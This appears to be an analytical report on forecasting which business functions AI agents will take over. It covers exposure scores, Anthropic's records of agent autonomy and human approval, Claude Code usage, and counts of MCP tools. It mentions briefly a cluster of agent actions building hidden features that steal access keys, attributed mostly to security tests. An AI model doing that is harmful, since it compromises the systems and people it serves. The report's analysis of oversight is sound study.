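β = 3/8 + ½ × 4/8 = 0.625

ζ = 3/8 + 4/8 = 0.875

Setting the limit is the only consequential decision on the list, but it adds 0.125 to β, half as much as writing the report. The analyst's score would also be the same whether the bank banned software from setting limits or already let an agent set all of them.

### How the 2023 labels have aged

The 2023 instructions described a model that could accept up to 2,000 words of input and had no information about the past year unless the user supplied it, so summarising a longer document or looking up a recent fact online counted as E2. Ordinary AI products now do both without extra software.

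If every E2 task became E1, the credit analyst's β would rise from 0.625 to 0.875, and the average occupation's β in the human ratings from 0.30 to 0.46. Not every label would change, but even a partial shift would alter the ranking of occupations. An occupation with all its tasks at E2 would rise from 0.5 to 1, while one with half its tasks at E1 and half at E0 would stay at 0.5.

Researchers have begun to replace the old ratings. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) keeps the 50% threshold but applies it to current AI systems. But the 2023 scores by Eloundou and colleagues remain influential. Slides from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) show that the bureau used them to identify the occupations that generative AI was most likely to affect. BLS combined several measures to create the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that accompany its 2025–35 employment projections. According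 to TechInformed, it warns against reading the categories as forecasts of AI adoption.

### Exposure compared with actual use

In a 2026 study of AI and the labour market, Anthropic compared β with the tasks for which people used its model Claude. Tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible in early 2023 (β of 0.5 or 1) accounted for 97% of use, and those with a β of 1 accounted for 68%. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that about 44% of all tasks have a β below 0.5, a share that matches GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4 gave 14% of tasks the label E1, which is equivalent to a β of 1, so these tasks drew almost five times as much use as they would have if people had used Claude equally for every task.

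The ratings were much less useful for predicting how much AI would be used. Anthropic puts β at 94% for computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33% of their tasks. For office and administrative occupations, β was 90%. The two scores are too close to help much in predicting whether agents will arrive first in IT or office administration.

Anthropic also calculates "observed exposure", in which automated use gets full weight and use that assists a person gets half. The Decoder reports that the highest scores were 74.5% for computer programmers, 70.1% for customer service representatives and 67.1% for data entry workers. In the 2023 human ratings, the three occupations with the highest β were survey researchers, writers and interpreters. Anthropic sets a task's observed exposure to zero if its β is below 0.5, so the measure is not an independent test of β and cannot be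 used to find tasks that the 2023 raters wrongly thought AI could not speed up.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, provides a more independent test of the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. It analysed about 200,000 American conversations with the Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to a list of 332 work activities. The researchers then scored each occupation by how many of its activities people used the chatbot for, how often the chatbot completed the task and how much of the activity it could handle. Weighted by employment, the correlation between these scores and the older ratings was 0.73, so the older ratings account for about half of the variation in the newer scores. The older ratings were too low for proofreaders and software developers. The error for software developers is serious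 for a forecast about agents, because firms now use agents widely for coding.

Tomlinson and colleagues also separated what users were trying to do from what the chatbot did. Financial occupations leaned towards work that the chatbot performed itself, which the researchers describe as a sign that workers may delegate tasks. But executing financial transactions was 59 times as common among users' goals as among the chatbot's actions. For example, a chatbot might explain how to make a payment that the user then makes.

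Some of the disagreement between exposure and use may come from errors in measuring use. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) cites a survey of workers in which the top 5% of tasks made up 19% of generative AI use, compared with 57% in data from chats, probably because researchers assign too many conversations to a few generic O*NET tasks. Bing Copilot was also a free consumer product. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that 82% to 89% of the use of Microsoft's workplace chatbot was for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT.

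### From occupations to a business function

Eloundou and colleagues scored each industry by averaging the scores of its occupations, weighted by the number of workers in each. A forecaster can score a business function the same way but first has to decide which occupations belong to it.

For customer service, the choice makes little difference. Tomlinson and colleagues give these scores and employment figures:

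| Occupation | US workers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2.86 million | 0.408 |
| Computer user support specialists | 0.69 million | 0.334 |
| Counter and rental clerks | 0.39 million | 0.344 |

The weighted average is 0.39. If the forecaster assigns the support specialists to IT and the clerks to sales, the score is 0.41.

In finance, choosing the weights is the harder problem. Suppose a bank's finance department has 50 financial clerks, 40 specialists such as credit analysts, and ten managers. Tomlinson and colleagues give financial clerks a score of 0.24, financial specialists 0.23, and the group that includes financial managers 0.14. Weighted by headcount, the department scores 0.23. But O*NET lists approving and rejecting loans among financial managers' tasks, so the ten managers may make most of the consequential decisions. If they make 60% of them, the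 specialists 30% and the clerks 10%, weighting by decisions lowers the score to 0.18.

Weighting exposure scores by headcount is right for estimating how much of a department's work AI could affect, but forecasting delegation requires weighting them by decisions. Nobody publishes decision weights, although O*NET's ratings of how much workers' decisions matter could be a rough substitute. Such weights would only partly solve the problem, because a manager's score combines tasks like writing emails with decisions like approving loans.

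Weighted by headcount, customer service scores 0.39, computer occupations 0.29 and finance 0.23. But among firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey, agents were more common in coding than in customer communications, so a forecaster using these scores would have ranked customer service and IT in the wrong order.

The scores also contain no dates. To turn a score of 0.39 into a year of arrival, a forecaster would need to know when functions with similar scores reached the chosen threshold, and no such record exists for agents. A score of 0.39 does not mean that AI can do 39% of the work. Tomlinson and colleagues caution that the level of a score depends heavily on how much use an activity needs before it counts, so comparisons between occupations are more reliable.

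### Scores made for agents

*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) tries to measure delegation directly. Two of Anthropic's models rated 18,796 O*NET tasks on four levels: no useful role for an agent, step-by-step assistance to a person, partial delegation and full delegation. A task is fully delegable if an agent with the necessary access can finish it to a competent worker's standard, and a person only has to assign it and accept the result. Partial delegation includes tasks where the agent does most of the work but someone has to review it before use.

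In October 2026, 35.2% of task time was at least partly delegable to AI and 2.5% was fully delegable, weighted by employment in 146 countries. The distinction matters for business functions because every task in each occupation below was at least partly delegable, but the fully delegable share varied widely.

| Occupation | Likely function | Fully delegable |
|---|---|---|
| Contact centre salespersons | Sales or customer service | 43.1% |
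| Accounting associate professionals | Finance | 35.5% |
| Personnel clerks | Human resources | 22.4% |
| Payroll clerks | Finance or human resources | 16.1% |
| Database designers and administrators | IT | 6.4% |

A forecaster using only the broader measure would see a five-way tie. The narrower measure ranks database work last, although an unsupervised agent can do great damage in a database.

However, the narrower measure is less certain. Human raters scored 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers and considered 50 of them fully delegable. The models rated 42 of those 50 one level lower. The disagreement was almost entirely about whether a person still had to check the result, which determines whether a firm can delegate the task.

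The ratings also depended on the instructions given to the model. With neutral instructions, the main model rated 37.6% of a test sample of tasks as at least partly delegable. When the instructions described it as a coding agent with tools, the same model gave that rating to 56.8% of the same tasks.

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, based their scores on text similarity instead of people's judgements. They collected about 888,000 "skill files", which are written instructions for agents, from the code-sharing site GitHub and measured how similar each file's description was to each O*NET task. Computer programmers and software testers scored highest. Among occupations that require a master's degree or more, scores fell as pay rose, perhaps because higher-paid work is hard to specify in advance or because professionals choose not to automate it.

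Building an agent takes more commitment than asking a chatbot a question, so skill files are better evidence than chatbot questions that people intend to delegate work. But a published file doesn't show that any firm runs the agent, and GitHub's users are mostly technical people. Similar wording can also distort the rankings. Industrial production managers ranked seventh, perhaps because their tasks and many skill files share general management language, while customer service representatives ranked outside the top 20.

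The correlations show how differently these measures rank occupations.

| Measure | With Eloundou scores | With observed use of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Delegability, rated by AI models | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Similarity to skill files (rank correlation) | 0.47 | 0.26 |

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño said in advance that a correlation above 0.80 with the older exposure scores would mean their index added little. They accept that the index does not provide a new ranking of occupations and that its value lies in the levels of delegation and the reasons tasks fall short. The skill files do produce a different ranking, but it correlates even more weakly with observed use, so it is unclear whether it is a better forecast or just a noisier one.

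### How much involvement workers want

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about a total of 844 computer-based tasks in their jobs. Before answering, the workers talked about their work in a short recorded interview and considered whether they enjoyed the task and feared for their job. They then rated how much they wanted AI to do the task for them and, on a five-point scale, how much human involvement it should have. At H1 the agent works entirely alone, at H3 person and agent are equal partners, and at H5 the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement. A panel of 52 AI experts rated what was technically feasible.

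Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9%, and a lower level on about a quarter. Equal partnership was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, mostly to free up time for more valuable work. But their desire for automation correlated only weakly (0.17) with experts' ratings of AI's capability, so an exposure score is a poor stand-in for workers' willingness to hand over a task.

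It is less clear what the workers' answers predict. Workers said how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so their answers about involvement mix what they want with what they think AI can do. Managers usually decide whether to deploy an agent, and they may accept less human involvement than their staff want. The ten occupations whose workers most favoured automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use around the start of 2025. That could mean that wanting automation does not lead to use, or that those workers did not yet have suitable tools.

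The experts' ratings may be more useful for forecasting. The experts judged that agents could do most of a computer programmer's tasks alone, but that most of an IT project manager's tasks needed considerable human input. Coding did become one of the most common uses of agents, at least in British finance. But the experts also put proofreaders and travel agents in the same category as programmers, so they may have been right about coding by chance.

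### Why saving time is different from handing over a decision

The main objection to using exposure scores to predict which tasks firms will delegate to agents is that firms consider much more than the time saved. They have to ask whether the agent is allowed to make the decision, who is liable for a mistake, whether anyone can undo the mistake and how easily someone can check the result.

The 2023 labels omit this information even where the raters had it. The raters' instructions assign the label E2 both to scheduling a restaurant reservation and to prescribing allergy medication. According to the instructions, a human must still make the final decision on the prescription, but this doesn't affect the label. Conversely, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño argue that an agent may be able to reconcile a bank statement with a ledger from start to finish, although a chatbot without access to either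 would have saved little time.

Their index partly addresses the objection by recording four barriers: physical work, accountability, the need for personal trust, and access to systems or places. Accountability was a barrier for 44.8% of professionals' work, weighted by importance and frequency, but only 10.8% of clerks' work. This suggests that agents may take over clerks' tasks before those of the professionals they work with, even where both are highly exposed. The four barriers don't include reversibility, so preparing a payment and sending it could get the same rating, though only the first is easy to undo.

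Researchers have started to measure, at least indirectly, how easy tasks are to check. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scores each O*NET task by how much it involves doing work or assessing, verifying and approving it. A forecaster could use this to separate the analyst who prepares a loan from the manager who approves it. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores how well tasks suit reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from feedback. Tasks tend to score higher when success is easy to measure. Lee and colleagues point out that gas plant operators and railway conductors rank high on this measure but not on scores based on language models.

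Easy checking makes delegation more attractive only if the check comes before a mistake does harm. Automatic tests can catch an agent's bad code before it reaches customers. An accountant can just as easily spot a payment to the wrong supplier the next morning, but the money may already be gone.

The 0.93 correlation between exposure and delegability shows that work AI can speed up is mostly work agents could do. It does not settle the objection, because the models rated only technical feasibility, and their instructions excluded what employers do and what the law allows. Whether the same occupations come first also depends on whether firms will let agents do the work.

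Defenders of exposure scores can reply that usage data have a worse gap, because they cover only what people already do. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but in 2026 Anthropic had still not observed Claude doing it. A forecaster cannot tell from usage alone whether such a task is impossible for AI, illegal to automate or about to be automated. *Who Counts as Exposed?* similarly points out that low use may reflect slow adoption or use on another company's platform. Records of what agents do are closer to delegation than chats are, but they also leave out work that nobody has given to agents.

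Exposure scores have worked well for ruling tasks out. The 44% of tasks with an exposure score (β) of 0 accounted for only 3% of Claude use. But the scores help little in predicting which business functions agents will reach first, because finance, IT, human resources, marketing and customer service all consist mostly of office work that the raters considered feasible for AI. To rank these functions, a forecaster would need to know who may approve each decision, who bears the consequences of a mistake and whether anyone can reverse it.

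## Anthropic's records of what its customers' agents do

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic used records of agents at work to estimate whether a person approves an agent's decisions and whether anyone can undo them. Exposure scores contain no information about either question.

### Single actions and whole sessions

One of Anthropic's two sources was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which thousands of customers use to run agents they designed themselves. Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same task, so Claude assessed each call separately. Suppose a shop's agent looks up an order, reads the refund policy and then refunds the customer. The sample would probably include at most one of these three calls, and only the refund changes anything. A forecaster can learn from the sample how many calls agents made in customer service,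 but not how many refunds they granted.

The other source was Claude Code. Anthropic runs this product itself, so it can follow a session from the first instruction to the last action and see when the user approved actions automatically or interrupted the agent. But people overwhelmingly use Claude Code to write software, so Anthropic's findings on how users come to trust agents are based almost entirely on programming, while its findings on other business functions are based on isolated calls.

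### Scores for risk and autonomy

Claude gave each API call one score from 1 to 10 for risk and another for autonomy. A risk of 1 means nothing bad follows if the action goes wrong, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. Autonomy is low if the agent seems to be carrying out explicit instructions and high if it seems to be operating independently. Anthropic didn't set rigid criteria for each level and relied on Claude's general judgement. It treats the scores as a way to compare actions, so a 6 doesn't mean twice the risk of a 3.

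Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores. These are some of the clusters with high averages on at least one scale:

| Work | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden features that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Showing patients' medical records to users who ask | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
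| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The riskiest cluster also had very high autonomy, but Anthropic believes that many calls of this kind came from security tests. In the rest of the table, agents had the most autonomy where little could go wrong. Fixing live web applications, the closest match to the hypothetical retailer's server agent, was in the middle on autonomy. Agents also had high autonomy in some nontechnical work, such as sorting customer service requests, where they scored above 6.

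Cryptocurrency trades received an average risk score half that of displaying a medical record, which is strange because a trade moves money. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and Claude may have scored them low because many looked like simulations or involved small sums.

An average can also hide a few high-risk calls. If 95 calls in a cluster of 100 have a risk of 2 and the other five have a risk of 9, the cluster's average is 2.35. Anthropic also excluded clusters with too few calls or customers. A forecaster would like to find the first few firms to give an agent some unusual power, but this exclusion makes them the most likely to be missing.

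### How often a person was involved

Anthropic found that 73% of calls appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

The 73% can include calls where a person steered the agent's work without approving the particular action, so it is not an approval rate. It is also probably too high, because Claude sometimes mistook a message that the agent was only moderating for a person's involvement. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, those marking calls as having no person involved were nearly always right, so at least about 27% of calls had no person visibly involved.

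The calls most relevant to consequential delegation are those that were irreversible and had no person involved. About 8,000 calls in the sample appeared irreversible. If people were involved in these as often as in other calls, about 2,200 of them, or 0.2% of the sample, had no person involved. The true number could be anywhere from zero to 8,000, depending on how closely firms supervise irreversible actions.

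Even that number would not show how many decisions were consequential. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and most such emails do no harm. A reversible action can still do harm. A bank can restore a credit limit that an agent wrongly cut, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment.

People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may bring harder tasks. If the first explanation is right, approval should disappear earliest in functions where one job takes hundreds of steps, while a manager could easily keep approving refunds that take three steps.

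### How delegation grew with experience

In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic describes this as trust building gradually, though some users may have just needed time to change a default they disliked.

The rise may also partly reflect who reaches 750 sessions. Anthropic's sample covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time to separate this effect from learning.

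Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic takes the increase as evidence of active monitoring. The reasons for interrupting weaken this evidence a little. Across all users, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users' reasons are the same, they interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. That could be enough if the agent rarely makes mistakes, but the interruption rate alone doesn't show how many mistakes they missed.

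The longest stretches of independent work grew as well. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. This suggests that users were gradually giving agents freedom that existing models could already handle, so a forecast of AI capabilities would not be enough to predict when users will delegate work. After mid-January, as the number of users doubled, very long turns became somewhat shorter, probably in part because new users gave the agent smaller tasks.

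The model's behavior also affects how much autonomy it has. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. If a provider trained its model to ask less often, its customers would delegate more even if none of them changed a setting.

### The default changed in August

These figures describe a period when new users had to opt in to automatic approval. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An automated check now reviews each action, allowing it if it seems safe and blocking it if it seems risky. In late October, Anthropic began extending this default to most Claude apps. It was to notify administrators at large firms on its enterprise plan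 before the change reached them.

A new user who keeps the default therefore delegates from the first session. The automatic check should also make the delegated decisions less consequential, because it is meant to block destructive and irreversible actions. A forecaster who saw only the rate of automatic approval would notice the earlier delegation but miss the lower stakes. The old learning curve also no longer predicts how new users will behave, because their starting point now reflects Anthropic's choice of default rather than their own trust.

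People may have given little scrutiny to the requests they approved before the change. Users approved 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, and Anthropic suspects that many clicked without reading. But most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful reviewer would also have approved nearly all of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they evidently did judge what the agent was going to do, though they judged each step much less. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission requests switched off.

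### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how users and Claude divided planning and execution in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

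The study didn't rate decisions by their stakes, so it doesn't show that people keep the important ones. If the retailer's engineer asks an agent to speed up the checkout page, the engineer has made the planning decision. The agent then chooses the command, and a wrong command could erase the customer database. In a finance department, a manager might ask an agent to pay this month's invoices. Deciding which invoices are genuine and which account to pay would count as execution, although a mistake in either could lose the company money.

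A typical instruction led to about ten actions. It led to about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. In about 2% of sessions, Claude averaged more than 100 actions per instruction. Users could still have approved those actions one at a time, so long chains of actions suggest delegation but don't prove it.

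Claude also took more actions per instruction when people knew the subject, about five for those it rated as novices at the task and 12 for those it rated as experts. Expertise here means knowledge of the subject, not programming skill. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but counts as an expert because they know exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce.

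Operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, also grew from 14% to 21% of sessions, while fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Deploying software can immediately affect customers, so this shift may have made agents' mistakes more harmful even if agents had no more autonomy than before.

The study excludes programs that run Claude Code without a conversation, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of the tool's activity. In many of these cases, nobody is present to make execution decisions, so the share of decisions that people make across all uses of Claude Code is probably lower than the study's averages.

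### Would finance and human resources follow?

Anthropic leaves open whether other fields will repeat the pattern in programming. Code is easy to test before release, but checking an agent's answer in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as producing it, so trust in agents could grow more slowly there.

How often a task is repeated may also matter. Suppose people in every function need 750 sessions to reach the same level of trust. A clerk who handles 40 invoices a day, one per session, would get there in about four working weeks. A personnel manager who fills 20 vacancies a year, one per session, would need more than 37 years. The real difference would be smaller, because firms can pool experience and an agent that screens applications makes many decisions per vacancy. But the example suggests that routine payments are more likely than hiring to follow programming's learning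 curve.

Jobs also differ in how often people learn of an agent's mistakes. A supplier who doesn't get paid will complain, so the clerk learns of the mistake, but an employer rarely finds out that a rejected applicant would have been excellent. This lack of feedback could keep managers cautious, because they get little evidence that the agent is reliable, or lead them to trust it too quickly, because they see few of its errors. Anthropic's data can't show which effect is stronger, since programmers usually find out when code fails.

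There is better evidence that use of agents spreads to other functions. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. In January 2026, OpenAI's engineers already did more than half of their AI work in Codex, measured by the text it produced, while the share in functions such as legal and recruiting was close to zero. Those functions reached about 20% by early April and then 75% within a month, a much faster rise than the engineers'.

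OpenAI is an extreme case because its staff know the models well, face no limits on use and received training during this period. The data also show where people used an agent, but not what they let it do alone. A recruiter who has Codex collect interview notes adds as much to the total as one who has it reject candidates, if both tasks produce the same amount of text.

Heavy use may weaken supervision anyway. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff built tools to monitor the agents instead. A finance department whose agents produced that much could not have people read all of it either, though it could still require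 approval for the small part that moves money.

### Why counting calls favours software

Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the API calls in Anthropic's sample. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few per cent. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, is stronger than these figures support, because a function with few calls can still have many agents or decisions.

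The number of calls agents make can differ greatly from the number of consequential decisions they make. In a hypothetical example, a provider's customers use agents to fix software, decide on refunds and pay invoices. Each coding job takes 200 calls and ends with one consequential decision, whether to put the change into the live system. Deciding on a refund takes three calls, and paying an invoice takes ten.

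| Work | Jobs | Calls per job | Calls | Share of calls | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 67% | 4% |
| Refunds | 20,000 | 3 | 60,000 | 20% | 80% |
| Invoices | 4,000 | 10 | 40,000 | 13% | 16% |

Coding accounts for 67% of the calls and the fewest decisions. A random sample of a million calls would give almost exactly the same percentage, so a larger sample would not help.

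The reversal depends on how many consequential decisions a coding job contains. If each job contained 25 instead of one, coding would have 25,000 decisions and would overtake refunds. That is possible for an agent that changes live systems throughout a job, but unlikely for one that edits files in a test copy. The conversion is simple if the rate is known:

consequential decisions = tool calls × consequential decisions per call

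If customer service made up 2% of Anthropic's sample, software would have 25 times as many calls. Customer service would still have a larger number of consequential decisions if it had more than 25 times as many per call. In the invented example, refunds have one decision every three calls and coding has one every 200, a ratio of about 67. Software's actual lead in calls is good evidence that it has the most agent activity, but the lead is too small to establish that it has the most consequential decisions.

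Counting sessions removes some of this bias. *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) reports that in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, business operations accounted for the most sessions in May 2026 and software development for 8.7%. But programmers mostly code in Claude Code, so the Cowork figure doesn't correct the API figure. Session counts also don't measure the number of decisions, since someone could use one session to pay 500 invoices and another to format a slide.

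### Agents and chat at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's data have a similar problem with heavy users. Johnston and colleagues compared how many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) Codex and ChatGPT produced. They calculated Codex's share in two ways for people with business accounts whose job titles they knew.

| Job | Codex share for the average user | Codex share of all tokens in the job |
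|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 26.8% | 88.3% |
| Legal staff | 1.9% | 17.6% |

A few people can create a gap this large. If two of 100 lawyers used only Codex and the other 98 used only ChatGPT, the average user's Codex share would be 2%. If each of the two also produced 10.5 times as many tokens as each of the others, Codex's share of all tokens would be 17.6%. Engineers' actual Codex share was 14 times that of legal staff for the average user, but five times as a share of all tokens. The average user's share is closer to measuring how widely agents have spread within a function, while the share of all tokens is closer to measuring how much of the function's AI output comes from agents.

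Separating agents from chat by product is also imprecise, because people use Codex and ChatGPT for both. In the week before 11 June 2026, about 60% of turns in Codex used a tool, compared with 22% in ChatGPT.

According to OpenAI, the number of non-developers using Codex in organisations grew 189-fold after August 2025, faster than the number of developers. Codex started as a programming tool and probably had few such users at first, so this growth does not mean that they now outnumber developers. But it does suggest that software's share of agent activity could fall quickly, and that Anthropic's figure of nearly 50%, from late 2025 and early 2026, may already be out of date.

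Microsoft's records are harder to use for this purpose. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) says the number of active agents in the company's office software grew 15-fold in a year. An agent counts as active if a person used it at least once in the past 28 days or it completed at least one run on its own. A search assistant that someone consulted once therefore counts as much as an agent that updates customer records every night. Microsoft could make the figure much more useful by publishing the two kinds of activity separately for each business function.

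### What Anthropic cannot see

If call centres prefer another provider's models, customer service will look less advanced in Anthropic's sample than it is. An agent that a bank runs on its own computers with a freely available model will not appear in the sample. Combining records from several providers would help with the first problem but not the second.

Privacy rules also prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading customers' data to check Claude's labels, so they could validate the labels only against internal data, where possible. A consistent mistake by Claude, such as treating financial actions as harmless when they resemble a simulation, would distort the comparison between functions. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out in a sample of this size.

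Human review that Anthropic can't see also distorts its records more in some fields than in others. A bank's agent might prepare a payment through the API and leave it in the bank's own software, where two employees must release it. Anthropic could record this as an autonomous financial action, although the bank hasn't delegated the decision to pay. Finance departments commonly separate preparing a payment from releasing it, so this error may be more frequent there than in marketing. The share of calls without a visible person could therefore overstate delegation in finance, even if Claude labelled every call correctly.

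Simulated actions are probably most common at the top of the risk scale. A security company that runs the same staged attack thousands of times would add thousands of high-risk, high-autonomy calls to the records, even though no firm had trusted an agent with a real decision. The records can also understate delegation. If a company tests an agent for months with a person watching every call, then releases it on a small scale without supervision, most of the agent's calls would still show a person involved after the company had begun delegating.

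## Counting the tools built for agents

Anthropic can see only what its own customers' agents do. Stein, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, took a broader but less detailed view by counting 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Developers have to build a tool before agents can use it, so a count of tools might show where agents will be used before surveys or usage records do.

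*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that provides the agent's software with a list of tools, such as tools for checking the weather or sending an email, and runs a tool when the agent calls it.

### Finding and sorting the tools

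Stein searched GitHub for projects with at least one star that mentioned "mcp server", and added servers from Smithery, an online catalogue. Stein then used Claude to read the descriptions of the 73,338 candidates and remove documentation and unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers with clearly described tools, an average of about nine each.

Claude then sorted each tool by what it does. Perception tools, such as internet search, read data. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, analyse it. Action tools make changes outside the agent, such as editing files or transferring cryptocurrency.

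O*NET's list of 18,796 tasks was too long for Claude to read at once, so it matched each tool to a task in three steps. It chose one of 12 broad domains, then one of about 33 groups of tasks within that domain, and finally one of about 47 tasks within that group, which meant considering around 92 options in total. Claude could not correct an early mistake, so if it put an invoicing tool under IT, it could then choose only among IT tasks.

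Stein used monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, two registries programmers install software from, as a rough measure of use. Only 3,854 of the servers, or one in five, had download data.

### Software's lead, and what it includes

| Domain | Share of published tools | Share of server downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Software and other IT | 67% | 90% |
| Business management, finance and customer service | 18% | 5% |
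| Scientific research and technical analysis | 5% | 3% |
| Art and culture | 3% | under 1% |
| Education, human resources and training | 1% | under 1% |
| Everything else | 5% | 1% |

Business tools make up a much larger share of published tools than of downloads. Developers may be writing business tools that few people want, or business users may get their tools without downloading them, such as through a connection built into a chatbot.

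The domains are too broad to rank business functions. Finance shares a domain with customer service, and human resources shares another with schools. Stein also grouped the tools by occupation, which separates some of these functions. Sales occupations had 10% of tools, and business and financial occupations had 5%, but each group had only 1% or 2% of downloads.

Software's 90% also includes many tools that are not specific to software work. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer, accounted for 45% of tool downloads. Tools matched to computing occupations accounted for 92%. Since only 8% of downloads fell outside computing, general-purpose tools within computing made up at least 37% of all downloads, or at least 40% of computing downloads. An agent could also use these tools to fill in a supplier's payment form or reject a job applicant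 on a recruitment site.

This problem is growing, because general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads during the study. If that continues, Stein expects tool counts to become less informative about individual sectors. Stein proposes tracking skill files, the written instructions for agents that Lee and colleagues compared with O*NET tasks. A skill file for reconciling invoices suggests finance work even if the agent uses an ordinary browser.

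### The rise of action tools

Action tools rose from 27% of tool downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Tools for particular software packages drove the increase at first, and tools for controlling browsers and computers drove it later. The share of action tools also rose among servers published by registered companies, from 21% to 71%, so hobbyists' projects cannot explain the trend.

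But Stein's method of estimating use from downloads probably exaggerates how much agents act. The download counts are for whole servers, so the study treats each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Suppose people install two servers 100 times each. One has five tools for reading a database. The other controls a browser, with 15 tools for clicking and typing and five for reading pages.

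| Server | Installations | Counted as perception | Counted as action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database reader | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| Browser control | 100 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Total | 200 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

Action tools account for 60% of the total, even if every agent with the browser server only reads web pages. Servers with many tools also count for more than servers with few.

A few popular servers can greatly affect the totals. The top 13 servers on NPM accounted for 79% of its downloads, and the top 13 on PyPI for 43%. If several of them are browser tools, the rise in action tools could largely reflect the success of a few products. The direction of the trend is still credible, because human labellers agreed with Claude on 81% of tools when sorting them into perception, reasoning and action. This was the most reliable of the study's classifications.

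The trend does not show how much autonomy the agents have, and many of the actions are minor, such as saving a draft to a file.

### A score for the stakes

To estimate how much the tools' actions matter, Stein used a question from O*NET's survey of workers. It asks what results their decisions usually have on other people or on their employer's reputation, image or money. The five answers run from "no results", which counts as 1, to "very important results", which counts as 5. The average for an occupation converts to a score from 0 to 100:

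score = (average answer − 1) / 4 × 100

In O*NET OnLine's *Software Developers*, 13% of developers said their decisions had no results, 31% said minor results and 49% said moderate results. The remaining 7% must have chosen one of the top two answers, so the average is between 2.50 and 2.57, and the score is 38 or 39.

Stein treats scores below 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high. Each tool takes the score of the occupation whose task it matches. Most action tools served medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Relatively few served low- or high-stakes occupations, though the high-stakes tools included some for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones.

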